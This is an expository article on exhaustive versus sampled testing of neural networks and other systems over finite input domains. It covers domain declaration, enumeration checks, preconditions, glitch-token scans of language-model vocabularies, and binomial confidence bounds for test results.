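# Exhaustive and Sampled Evaluation on Finite Task Domains

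## Tasks, domains and the two ways of testing

Sampled evaluation and exhaustive evaluation are two ways of testing a computer system against a rule that determines the correct answers. In a sampled evaluation, the tester runs the system on some of its possible inputs and infers something about the others. In an exhaustive evaluation, the tester runs it on every possible input. Nearly all software testing is sampled, because nearly all software accepts more inputs than anyone could run. The exceptions are small tasks over discrete symbols, such as arithmetic on short numbers, check digits, calendar rules, and sorting or counting in short lists. These tasks are useful for studying neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights rather than from instructions a person can read. On a small task, a researcher can compare a network's score on a sample with its behaviour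 on every input to see how accurate the sample score was.

### Terms

A task consists of a set of inputs and a specification. The declared domain is the exact, finite set of inputs that a claim about the system covers, and the tester fixes it in writing. The specification is the rule that gives the correct output for each of those inputs. It must not depend on the system under test or on the examples the system learned from.

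That last condition is easy to break. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied small networks whose learned computation can be extracted as Python code. One of their tasks, histogram, is to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so the correct labels for the list 1, 5, 1, 2 are 2, 1, 2, 1. Lists could hold up to seven values, so a list of seven 4s should be labeled 7 in every position. The training examples for one program happened to contain no label above 6. A tester who took those labels as the specification would never have tested a list that needs the label 7.

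The reference is the program or table that supplies the specified answers during a test. It differs from the specification because it can have bugs. If the system being tested has the same bug, both give the same wrong answer and the test passes.

For testing purposes, the system is a function that may or may not match the specification. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) uses the simplest form of this set-up, with a finite domain, a class of functions that send each input to 0 or 1, and one target function in that class. A real system behaves as a function only when nothing except the input can change its answer. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, observes that a digital system's run becomes a definite computation once its random bits and the responses from outside are specified. A test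 therefore always applies to a particular artifact, meaning one set of weights or one program in one execution setting.

A failing input is an input in the declared domain on which the system's complete answer is wrong. An addition input is therefore a failing input if even one digit of the system's sum is wrong. On an addition task, one of the networks that Lee and colleagues trained got 75.12% of individual output symbols right but only 2.73% of whole answers.

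The error rate is the probability of a wrong answer when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution *μ*. Let *D* be the declared domain, *s* the specification and *f* the system. The set of failing inputs is *E* = {*x* in *D* : *f*(*x*) ≠ *s*(*x*)}, and the error rate is *μ*(*E*). *E* depends only on the system and the task, but the error rate also depends on *μ*, so a claim of "99% accurate" is incomplete unless it states the distribution.

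### An example with eight inputs

Lu gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The task is to repair a lookup function on an array of three elements, alpha, beta and gamma, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The declared domain is the eight integers from −3 to 4. The specification requires the function to return the element at position *i* when *i* is 0, 1 or 2, and a default value for any other *i*.

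One candidate repair checks the index against the upper bound but not the lower bound. Lu's sampled test runs the inputs 0, 2, 3 and 4. The repair passes this test because it correctly returns alpha for 0, gamma for 2 and the default for 3 and 4. However, it returns gamma for −1, where the specification requires the default, so it fails a test of all eight inputs. A repair that checks both bounds passes on all eight.

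The wrong answer at −1 matches what Python returns for a negative index, which counts back from the end of the array. If the function follows that convention, −2 gives beta and −3 gives alpha, so the repair fails on three of the eight inputs.

The four tests were a reasonable choice. They include the last valid position and the first invalid one above it, which someone who had just added an upper bound would naturally check. They also cover half of the domain, a far larger share than a sampled test usually reaches. The faulty repair passed because of which four inputs were chosen. Only five of the 70 ways to choose four inputs from eight avoid −3, −2 and −1, so a random choice would have caught the fault 13 times in 14. If −1 had been the only failing input, a random choice of four would have missed it half the time.

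Lu's sampled test is also perfectly repeatable, so it gives the same wrong verdict on this program every time. Repeatability is a virtue in a test, but it doesn't show whether the program is correct on the inputs the test leaves out.

### Three claims that sound alike

After a successful test, a tester might make any of these claims about the system:

- It passed these tests. (None of the tested inputs is in *E*.)
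- Its error rate is at most *p* under this distribution. (*μ*(*E*) ≤ *p*.)
- It is correct on every input in this set. (*E* is empty.)

Lu's four tests show only that the incomplete repair passes those tests. Four inputs remain untested, and each could produce any of four outputs (alpha, beta, gamma or the default), so 4⁴ = 256 different functions on the domain would pass the same tests, and only one of them is correct. Lu advises anyone auditing a repair to distinguish correctness on the test suite from correctness of the program.

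An error rate depends on how the inputs are distributed. If all eight inputs are equally likely and the incomplete repair fails on the three negative ones, its error rate is 3/8. If the calling code never passes a negative number, the error rate is zero, but the fault remains and could cause failures if the calling code changes. A test result supports a claim about the error rate only if the tester drew the inputs at random from the relevant distribution, because the statistical confidence bound relies on random sampling. Four hand-picked inputs don't support such a bound, even if they were chosen sensibly.

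Correctness on every input implies the other two claims, as well as an error rate of zero under every distribution on the domain. The converse almost never holds. A bound on the error rate establishes correctness on every input only if it is smaller than the probability of the least likely input, because then even one failing input would push the error rate above the bound. On a domain of 327,680 equally likely inputs, the bound would have to be below about three in a million.

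The same gap appears in a network trained on the histogram task. The program that Lee and colleagues describe answered every list in its sampled test set correctly, but failed on seven copies of 4, returning six in every position. That list used only symbols and a length allowed in training. Lee and colleagues also ran a separate model of the same configuration on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values over six symbols, and it failed on 42.

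Forty-two failures in that domain is about one in 8,000. It is therefore true that the model errs on at most one list in 5,000, with all lists equally likely, but false that it always counts correctly. All 42 failures were on lists that contained some value six or seven times. An application that often sends long runs of a single value would encounter these failures far more often than once in 8,000 uses, and its builders could not tell this from the overall error rate.

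### Counting inputs

Exhaustive evaluation is an option only when the domain is small. Nearly every domain is finite in a strict sense, because every input to a digital computer is a string of bits of limited length, but a finite domain can still be too large to test in full. The size of a domain is the product of the number of choices at each position in the input.

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from plain-language specifications, then tried to certify each network on every input of a stated domain. One network implements an 8-bit arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that carries out arithmetic and logical operations. It takes one of five operations and two operands, each with 256 possible values, so it has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs. Running all of them took 4.5 seconds.

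Other domains in the same work are much larger. A routing network takes any 32-bit address, and a network for the Luhn check, a checksum used to detect typing errors in card numbers, takes any string of sixteen digits. The table compares these domains with short texts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^*k* possible texts of *k* tokens. The last column assumes a million tests per second for every domain.

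| Domain | Number of inputs | Time to run them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lu's lookup function | 8 | 8 microseconds |
| 8-bit arithmetic-logic unit | 327,680 | 0.3 seconds |
| Histogram lists of one to seven values | 335,922 | 0.3 seconds |
| Texts of 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 42 minutes |
| All 32-bit addresses | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 72 minutes |
| Sixteen-digit strings | 10¹⁶ | 317 years |
| Texts of 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | about 200,000 years |
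| Texts of 10 tokens | about 10⁴⁷ | about 3 × 10³³ years |

Few domains fall between those that can be tested exhaustively in minutes and those that would take longer than a lifetime. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible inputs by 50,000, so a computer 50,000 times as fast could handle only one more token in the same time. Ten tokens is a short sentence, and people routinely give language models inputs of many thousands. Running every input is therefore infeasible for open-ended text, and the choice between sampled and exhaustive evaluation arises only for tasks with short inputs over small alphabets.

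### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known sentence about testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, which he dated August 1969, Dijkstra (1970) argued that the programmer must demonstrate correctness as well as aim for it. The book version of the *Notes* concludes a section on reliability with the corollary that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". People usually quote this sentence alone, as though it were a law of logic, but the section derives it from an argument about the size of a domain.

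Dijkstra's example is testing whether a circuit in a machine at his university correctly multiplied two 27-bit integers. The number of different multiplications is finite, 2⁵⁴ or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, but at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs, is therefore limited to what Dijkstra calls "testing by sampling". Any feasible sample is a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

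So the "never" rests on the assumption that the domain is too large to run, together with the decision to treat the mechanism as a black box. Shrinking the operands removes the first of these. At 20 microseconds each, the 2⁵⁴ products of 27-bit integers take about 11,000 years. The products of 16-bit integers take a day, and those of 8-bit integers take 1.3 seconds. Nothing about the nature of testing has changed between these cases. An essay on the remark, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, makes the same reply: a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by testing all of them, and even where that is impossible, tests do prove the absence of bugs on the inputs tested. (Whether a complete run really amounts to a proof depends on some further conditions, such as the arithmetic being the same in the test as in use.)

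The part of the remark about the presence of bugs holds for domains of any size, because one failing input refutes a claim of correctness on any domain that contains it. In a companion piece, *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) compares this to a single counterexample refuting a mathematical conjecture, and complains that programmers whose code fails like to plead that the failure was only a very special case.

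Dijkstra argues that all 2⁵⁴ products must be right, even though the multiplier will perform practically none of them in its lifetime. Nobody knows in advance which few will be needed, and a programmer who writes "the product" wants to reason without knowing the values of the factors. He adds that reliability decays as programs grow. If each of *N* components has probability *p* of being correct, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like *p*^*N*, which for a thousand components at 0.999 each is about 0.37. This is a good argument for wanting correctness on a whole domain when other people will build on the system. It is weaker for a system that stands alone and receives inputs from a known distribution, where a low error rate may be enough.

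Dijkstra's solution to the 10,000 years of testing was to use the mechanism's internal structure, rather than treat it as a black box, so that reasoning could replace most of the test cases. The sixteen-digit strings in the table form a domain a little over half the size of his multiplier's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues covered all 10¹⁶ strings in a tenth of a second by working from the network's weights instead of running the network on each string.

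## How a finite task domain is declared

A declaration should be exact enough that two people working from it independently would generate the same inputs and mark the same answers wrong. For Lu's lookup function, it is enough to state that the inputs are the integers from −3 to 4. When the inputs are sequences, the tester must also specify the symbols, the permitted lengths, the encoding, any further conditions on an input, the required answer for every input, and the scoring rule.

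### Symbols, lengths and encoding

In the histogram task of Lee and colleagues, an input is a list of one to seven values, each from 0 to 5. In their sorting task, where the network returns a list in ascending order, an input has one to six values, each from 0 to 4. The networks also receive boundary tokens, which mark where an input begins or ends. Histogram inputs have only a start token, and sorting inputs have both a start and an end token.

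Lee and colleagues count these markers in the lengths they report, so a check "through length 8" covers lists of up to seven values for histogram and up to six for sorting. A reader who took it to mean eight histogram values would think the check covered about two million lists, six times the true number.

The encoding determines which inputs count as different. In the addition task, each operand has one or two digits. The numbers 5 and 05 are equal, but the network receives digits, so they are different inputs. With leading zeros there are 10 + 100 = 110 operands and 110² = 12,100 inputs. Without them there are 100 operands and 10,000 inputs. Lee and colleagues used two generators for this task, and only one of them could produce leading zeros. The description "addition of numbers with up to two digits" doesn't specify whether the 2,100 inputs with leading zeros belong to the domain.

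### Counting the domain independently

Once the symbols and lengths are fixed, the tester can calculate the size of the domain without generating any inputs. Six symbols give 6^*k* lists of *k* values, so the number of histogram inputs is

*N* = 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷.

Multiplying by 6 gives 6*N* = 6² + … + 6⁸, and subtracting *N* leaves 5*N* = 6⁸ − 6, so *N* = 1,679,610 / 5 = 335,922. The same steps for one to six values over five symbols give (5⁷ − 5)/4 = 19,530 sorting inputs. Both figures match the number of inputs Lee and colleagues ran.

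This calculation helps catch bugs in the enumerator, the program that generates the inputs. If its loop over lengths stopped one step early, it would produce 55,986 histogram lists and omit the 279,936 lists of seven values, which are five-sixths of the domain. The test would finish normally and might report no failures. Comparing the total with 335,922 exposes the bug, if the expected number came from the declaration and not from the enumerator's output.

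Besides checking that the total matches, the tester should confirm that the generated inputs are all different and all belong to the domain, since an enumerator could produce one list twice and leave out another. If the tester has tested 335,922 different members of a domain of 335,922, none is missing.

Calendar dates form a less regular domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report testing some trained networks on all 219,145 dates from 1600 to 2399, excluding the years 1900 to 2099. The remaining 600 years contain 219,000 days before leap days are added. Of those years, 150 are divisible by four, but 1700, 1800, 2100, 2200 and 2300 are not leap years, which leaves 145 leap days. An enumerator that treated every fourth year as a leap year would produce five invalid dates.

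### Required answers and scoring

The specification must determine the correct output for every input in the domain. Frequency ranking, another of Lee and colleagues' tasks, requires listing each distinct value once, from most to least frequent. In the list 5, 4, 5, 4, 1, both 5 and 4 occur twice, so this rule alone permits both 5, 4, 1 and 4, 5, 1. Lee and colleagues break ties by placing the value that appears first in the input first, so only 5, 4, 1 is correct.

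Their automated checker for this task did not enforce the tie rule. It checked only that the answer contained each distinct value and that the counts never increased from one position to the next, so it would have accepted 4, 5, 1. Any violation it found was a real failure, but a program could pass without following the full specification.

The scoring rule can change a result even more. The frequency-ranking network that Lee and colleagues selected as their baseline got 82.89% of output symbols right but only 16.45% of complete answers. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Two of the three symbols are right, but the ranking is wrong because it omits 3.

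The symbol score also depends on which positions the scorer includes. The network outputs a symbol at all seven positions of this list, but the ranking needs only three. The correct output at the other four is a filler symbol, which Lee and colleagues' scorer for the neural networks counted. If the network got all the filler right, it scored 6/7, or 86%, on this list despite getting one of the three ranking symbols wrong. Without the filler, the score would be 2/3, or 67%. A network that made exactly one mistake in every seven-symbol answer would get 86% of symbols right but no complete answers right.

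Symbol scores are useful for following a network's progress during training, when its complete answers may all still be wrong. They are a poor basis for claims about a task where the user needs the whole answer. The scoring rule can also determine which network a researcher reports. For example, Lee and colleagues chose their frequency-ranking baseline by its symbol score.

Tasks with numerical answers need a stated tolerance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave their language model thirty newly made specifications, five of them tax schedules. Their scoring rule allowed the tax networks an error of up to one dollar at every whole-dollar income from zero to two million. All five passed, with maximum errors of 7 to 11 cents, and the other 25 networks also met their rules. If the rule had required answers exact to the cent, the five tax networks would have failed, leaving 25 of the thirty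 passing.

### Preconditions and guards

Often the encoding can represent inputs for which the task has no sensible answer. A precondition excludes them from the domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list the preconditions of the networks they certified, the result when an input violates them, and a guard for each, meaning a cheap check that rejects or flags such inputs. The table below condenses their list. (They add conditions on the arithmetic, which affect whether a complete run counts as a proof.)

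| Task of the network | Precondition | Result outside it | Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit arithmetic, routing, Luhn check, tic-tac-toe | None beyond the input format (legal positions for tic-tac-toe) | – | Check the encoding |
| Day of the week | A real date from 1600 to 2399 | Some weekday | Validate the date |
| Value of a Roman numeral | Standard form, 1 to 3,999 | A value from the additive rule | Match against the standard form |
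| Sudoku validity | Every cell filled | "Invalid" for incomplete grids | Count the filled cells |
| Income tax, 2024 rates | Income from $0 to $2 million | A growing error | Flag higher incomes |
| Check in chess | At most one piece per square, one white king, kings not adjacent | Possible false check | Test the same conditions |
| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | Whole-number bonds within each atom's valence | Zero hydrogens for an atom with too many bonds | Compare bonds with valence |
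| Shortest path in a graph | Edge lengths 1 to 5, enough rounds of computation | 4,096 for any longer distance | Flag an output of 4,096 |
| Distance through a maze | Enough steps to reach the farthest cell, at most 1.39 million | The number of steps, for cells farther away | Flag an output equal to the number of steps |
| Finding genes in DNA | Letters A, C, G and T, known reading frame | "Not in a gene" for other letters | Check the letters |

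These failures are silent because a wrong output has the same form as a right one. If a caller enters 31 April, the calendar network returns a weekday, with no sign that the date doesn't exist. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so the range 1600 to 2399 covers exactly two cycles, or 292,194 dates. The declaration should also name the calendar, because Britain used the Julian calendar until 1752, and the date on an English letter from 1700 may fall on a different weekday from the one the network returns.

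For Sudoku, Bhattacharjee and colleagues simplify the specification by requiring all 81 cells to be filled. An incomplete grid with no repeated digits breaks no rule but isn't a solution, so a user might want either "valid" or "invalid" as the answer. The network returns "invalid" for such grids, but the precondition lets the researchers avoid deciding which answer is right. The domain still contains 9⁸¹ grids, about 2 × 10⁷⁷.

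The chess conditions are much looser than the rules of chess, and allow boards that no game could produce, such as one with twenty white queens. A network that is correct on every board meeting the conditions is also correct on every position that occurs in games, so the extra boards do no harm. The looser conditions are also easier to check, because a program can quickly count kings and compare their squares, whereas deciding whether legal moves can lead to a given position can be hard.

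### The domain and the generator

Training and test examples usually come from a generator, a program that produces inputs at random. The set of inputs a generator can produce may omit part of the domain or include inputs outside it, although the two sets are easily confused.

Lee and colleagues inherited an addition generator from earlier work that gave the second operand only one digit, although the task allowed two. Leading zeros aside, it could reach at most 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs. Sampling from it could never have tested 19 + 22, which one of their later networks got wrong. They corrected the generator before training.

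The first test of the chess network used random placements of pieces. Many of the boards were illegal, so the network's answers on them didn't matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the network again on 100,132 legal positions from 663 randomly played games and found no errors. They then used a logical solver to cover every board that met the declared conditions.

A generator can also change during a project. To improve frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues trained a network on new examples with three to seven values, although the original task allowed one to seven. The shortest failing input they reported afterward had two values. They count it as a failure on the task as originally specified, but not as evidence that the network fails within the new training range. If they had redefined the task as whatever the generator produces, this input would no longer have counted as a failure,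 even with the same network.

### Narrowing a domain after failures

That possibility leads to a serious objection to exhaustive evaluation. A tester can run the system, see which inputs it fails on, and remove them from the domain. Any system is perfect on the set of inputs it answers correctly, so the statement that a system is correct on every input of its declared domain shows little unless the reader knows how the tester chose the domain.

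Removing failing inputs from the domain need not look suspicious. The 42 failures of Lee and colleagues' histogram model all fall among the 222 lists in which some value occurs at least six times. A tester could declare the domain to be lists in which no value occurs more than five times, which sounds like a natural limit, and truthfully report that the model is correct on all 335,700 inputs. This would hide every known failure by excluding less than 0.1% of the original domain.

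One reply is to declare the domain and the scoring rule before testing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for their thirty new specifications. According to their file times, the scorer was in place at 14:09 and the language model submitted its networks between 14:12 and 14:15. They also kept a log of predictions, but it has no outside timestamp and they describe it as self-attested, so readers have to trust them about the order of events. Publishing the declaration first, or lodging it with a third party, would remove the need for that trust. Even then, a tester who knew from an earlier model that long runs of one value cause trouble could leave them out of the declared domain.

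Another reply is to report the excluded inputs. In the histogram example, the tester would have to state that the narrower domain omits 222 lists and that the model fails on 42 of them, or 19%. This makes the narrowing harmless, because the reader can reconstruct the original result. It also lets a tester correct an overly broad claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first recorded that their shortest-path network was exact at all sizes, then replaced this with a limit of 4,096 on the distance and published the failures above it. Narrowing the domain after the fact made their claim more accurate. But reporting exclusions works only if there was an earlier, wider domain to compare with.

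Neither reply helps when the domain was too small from the beginning. In that case, someone has to compare the domain with the inputs the system receives in use. For example, leaving out the 222 lists is harmless only if the application never sends one. This comparison requires records of actual inputs, and someone must repeat it when the use changes, but it is the only reply that addresses whether the domain was worth testing.

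A tester can also let the model's failures set the boundary, by a rule fixed beforehand. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, ran language models on every multiplication up to a given size, where the size is the larger of the two operands. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size up to which the model makes no mistake. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B have horizons of 22 and 42. Both are perfect up to 20 × 20, so a tester who chose that range could present them as equals. Up to 99 × 99, the smaller model gets 93.2% right and the larger one 98.6%.

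With a horizon, a tester can't exclude an inconvenient region and keep what lies beyond it. But a horizon is unstable, since a single error at size 10 reduces it from 100 to 9. The tester still chooses how to measure size and how to word the question.

### Lists without a rule and rules without a list

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions for comparing AI systems. The 2025 paper *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* describes evaluation as selecting items, scoring them and aggregating the scores. The selected items may be the whole benchmark or part of it. Testers often run every item, which is exhaustive only over that list and establishes how the system did on those questions under the scoring rule used.

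People usually run a fixed list of items to learn whether a model can do a wider task, such as solving school mathematics problems or repairing software. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, treats the score on a fixed set of items as a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity. A thousand addition problems are a sample of the 10,000 in the two-digit task, even if the tester runs all thousand. The tester could also run the other 9,000, but no rule generates every school mathematics problem, and there is no independent count of how many are missing from the list.

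Automated driving has the reverse difficulty. Engineers define an "operational design domain" for a driving system, meaning the conditions they designed it to work in, such as road types, places, weather and times of day. It might be divided motorways, in daylight, without snow, at speeds below 60 km/h. These conditions resemble a list of preconditions, and a vehicle needs something like a guard to detect when it is leaving them. An observer can usually tell whether a given moment of driving falls inside the domain, but nobody can list all such moments, because the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the light and the state of the road vary continuously, and terms such as "heavy rain" have no sharp boundary. Testers can therefore use the description to decide where to sample, but they cannot test the domain completely.

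### What can be listed for a language model

A tester can enumerate some small parts of a language model's input space, though not open-ended text. One way is to fix a prompt's wording except for one slot, then fill that slot with every operand in a range, every short string, or every token in the model's vocabulary. The filled templates form a finite domain. The declaration includes the template because changing the wording changes the domain. Sato measured multiplication horizons with five wordings over the same operands. For Qwen2.5-14B, the horizon was 26 when the prompt wrote the problem as "a\*b=" and 43 when it used "a x b = ?" with a slightly different instruction. Sato advises measuring several wordings and adopting the lowest result when safety matters.

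The vocabulary is the most natural list to test in full. Some of its tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training text, often because the developers built the vocabulary from different text. These under-trained tokens, of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best-known example, can cause garbled or unrelated output. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens across the vocabularies of many models. They ranked the tokens by an indicator computed from each model's weights and prompted the model with only the most suspicious 2%, so the prompting was not exhaustive. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when the prompt strongly called for repeating it.

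Before ranking, Land and Bartolo removed tokens that represent only part of a character, and "unreachable" tokens, which the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) never produces from text. They published the excluded tokens in separate tables. A declaration should state whether inputs are texts or token numbers, because an unreachable token can't occur when users supply text but can when a program passes token numbers directly to the model.

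For one model, OLMo v1.7, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 remaining tokens. This confirmed 191 as faulty, of which the 2% shortlist had found 175 (their main results table gives 178). Finding about 92% of the faulty tokens with 2% of the effort is a good result, but the shortlist missed 16 and may not do as well on other models. For Qwen1.5 32B, the prompts confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 shortlisted tokens. Since more than four-fifths of that shortlist was faulty, the cutoff probably excluded many more faulty tokens.

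*GlitchMiner* (2024) also avoids running the whole vocabulary, using an optimization method to search for tokens that leave the model uncertain. Such a search can find failing tokens efficiently, but it leaves the tokens it doesn't visit untested. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) later prompted ten models with every token in their vocabularies, which ranged from 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens failed at least one of these tasks.

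These rates are far above those of Land and Bartolo, mainly because the pass rule is much stricter. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 failures in Llama 3.1 8B, a later version with a vocabulary of the same size. Counting characters is difficult for language models even with ordinary words, and tokens that failed only that task make up 15% to 29% of the failures across the ten models. Without those tokens, Llama 3.1 8B would still have more than 15,000 failures. A statement that 17% of a model's tokens are faulty is therefore hard to interpret unless it also describes the three tasks and explains that failing one of them is enough to count.

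Testing every token also doesn't test every sentence in which a token may appear. Tang and colleagues examined this on five models. For each model, they took 2,000 of the failing tokens and used them in questions about named things, in copying tasks and in pieces of code. The models failed at least one of these tasks on 70.7% of the tokens. The contexts were too numerous to list, so this part of the study had to use a sample.

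## What a sample of test inputs supports

If a tester draws inputs at random and counts the failures, the count gives an upper limit on the error rate at a stated level of confidence.

### A sample with no failures

Suppose a system has error rate *p* and the tester draws *n* inputs independently from the stated distribution. The system passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean result would be surprising. The tester therefore rules out every value of *p* that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

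(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the 95% confidence bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred passes give a bound of 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

The 95% is how often the method gives a true bound, not the probability that this particular system meets the bound. Suppose a tester runs 300 tests on each of a hundred systems, all with an error rate of exactly 1%. About five will pass every test by luck. The tester will report with 95% confidence that each of these has an error rate below 1%, and will be wrong about all five. The method has still achieved its stated 95% rate, because it gave a true bound for the other 95 systems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly mistake a confidence interval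 for a statement about where the true value probably lies. Such a statement also requires a prior, meaning a view of how likely each error rate was before the test.

### Samples with some failures

If the system fails *x* of the *n* tests, the tester can compute a range for the error rate. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, has an upper limit *p*_U at which *x* or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. At its lower limit *p*_L, *x* or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. With C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*, the limits solve

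Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*_U^*i* (1 − *p*_U)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.025, summing from *i* = 0 to *x*,

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*_L^*i* (1 − *p*_L)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.025, summing from *i* = *x* to *n*.

Three failures in 1,000 tests give a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/*n*. This is higher than 3/*n* because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.

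Evaluations of language models often use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. For three failures in 1,000, it gives an interval of −0.04% to 0.64%, although an error rate can't be negative. When a model gets everything right, the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and wrongly implies that the test proved the model perfect.

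Bowyer and colleagues tested this formula on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but many current benchmarks are much smaller. One they list, from the AIME mathematics competition, has 15 problems. By the bound for clean samples, a model that solves all 15 could still have an error rate of 18% on similar problems.

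For small benchmarks, they recommend either the Wilson score interval, an approximation that works better near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval based on the initial assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. Each takes a line or two of code. They consider the exact interval unnecessarily wide.

That advice suits ordinary benchmarks better than nearly perfect systems. In their main simulation of single models, the true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so few of the simulated models had error rates near zero. A system that errs once in 6,000 inputs has a 15% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 tests. Whenever it does, the whole Wilson interval lies above the true error rate, so the interval misses the true rate three times as often as it should. The exact interval misses it at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. Here the Wilson interval overstates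 the error rate, which is often harmless in a safety argument but could mislead someone comparing two good systems.

### Sampling a finite domain

On a declared domain the tester knows the number of inputs, *N*, and can avoid drawing the same one twice. Suppose *k* of the inputs fail. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples of *n* different inputs, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of them contain no failing input. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of missing all *k* failures is

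C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

When *k* is small, this is close to (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*, because each failing input has a 1 − *n*/*N* chance of being left out of the sample. For example, a complete run showed that the histogram model fails on 42 of 335,922 lists. The table shows how a uniform sample would have done on that domain for different numbers of failures.

| Failing inputs | Chance that 2,000 tests miss them all | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
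| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.4% | 319,126 |
| 10 | 94% | about 87,000 |
| 42 | 78% | about 23,000 |
| 500 | 5% | about 2,000 |

The samples in the table are an illustration, not the test that Lee and colleagues ran. A tester who drew 2,000 lists would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time. Finding no failures in that sample would also be compatible with about 500 failing lists, or 0.15% of the domain, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule.

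If only one input fails, the tester has to run 95% of the domain to have a 95% chance of finding it. Drawing with repetition would take about a million draws, three times the size of the domain, because most of the later draws would repeat earlier ones.

### Ten-digit addition

In AdderBoard, a 2026 challenge maintained by the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Entrants may train the network or set its weights by hand. To qualify, a network must add at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs correctly. The test script also runs ten edge cases, including boundary values and the longest carries.

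Each of the two numbers being added can be anything from 0 to 9,999,999,999, so there are 10²⁰ possible pairs. Most entries on the leaderboard score 100%. *MicroAdder*, by evindor, reports that score for a trained network with 57 parameters (adjustable numbers), based on 10,010 correct answers out of 10,010. A test of 10,000 random pairs with no errors supports an error rate of at most 0.03%, which would still allow 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong sums across all possible pairs.

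The random part of the test could miss a systematic fault, such as one involving long carries. A carry passes through a position when the two digits there add to nine, which happens in a tenth of random pairs. A network might fail whenever a carry passes through five or more positions in a row. Only about one random pair in 44,000 contains such a carry, so this network would get all 10,000 pairs right about 80% of the time, even though it would be wrong on about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs. The edge cases would probably reveal this fault, because the tester chose some of them for their long carries.

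A score of 100% can also be weaker evidence than a lower score from a larger test. One trained network on the board is listed at 99.999% accuracy. That figure must come from more than 10,000 pairs, since a single error in 10,000 would give 99.99%. If the network's true error rate is 0.001%, it is more accurate than some networks that could easily get 10,000 pairs right.

### What the bound assumes

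The 3/*n* bound requires that the tester draws inputs independently from the stated distribution and that nobody has used the same test to choose the system. The bound applies to a system in use only if the inputs it receives there also follow that distribution.

A generator can change the distribution without anyone noticing. In the histogram task, a tester might pick a length from one to seven at random and then fill in the values. Only a seventh of the generated lists would then have seven values, compared with five-sixths of the domain. At least 36 of the 42 failing lists have seven values, so a sample of 2,000 from this generator would have at least a 93% chance of missing every failure, compared with 78% for a uniform sample. The bound would still hold for the generator's distribution, but it would be wrong to quote it as a bound on the share of all lists that fail.

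Tests are not independent if they tend to pass or fail together. Reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. In an extreme case, 1,000 questions would form 100 groups of ten whose results always agree. If the model passed every question, that would count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such groups also gives unreliable intervals on small benchmarks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses the same problem for conventional software, using cautious Bayesian methods.

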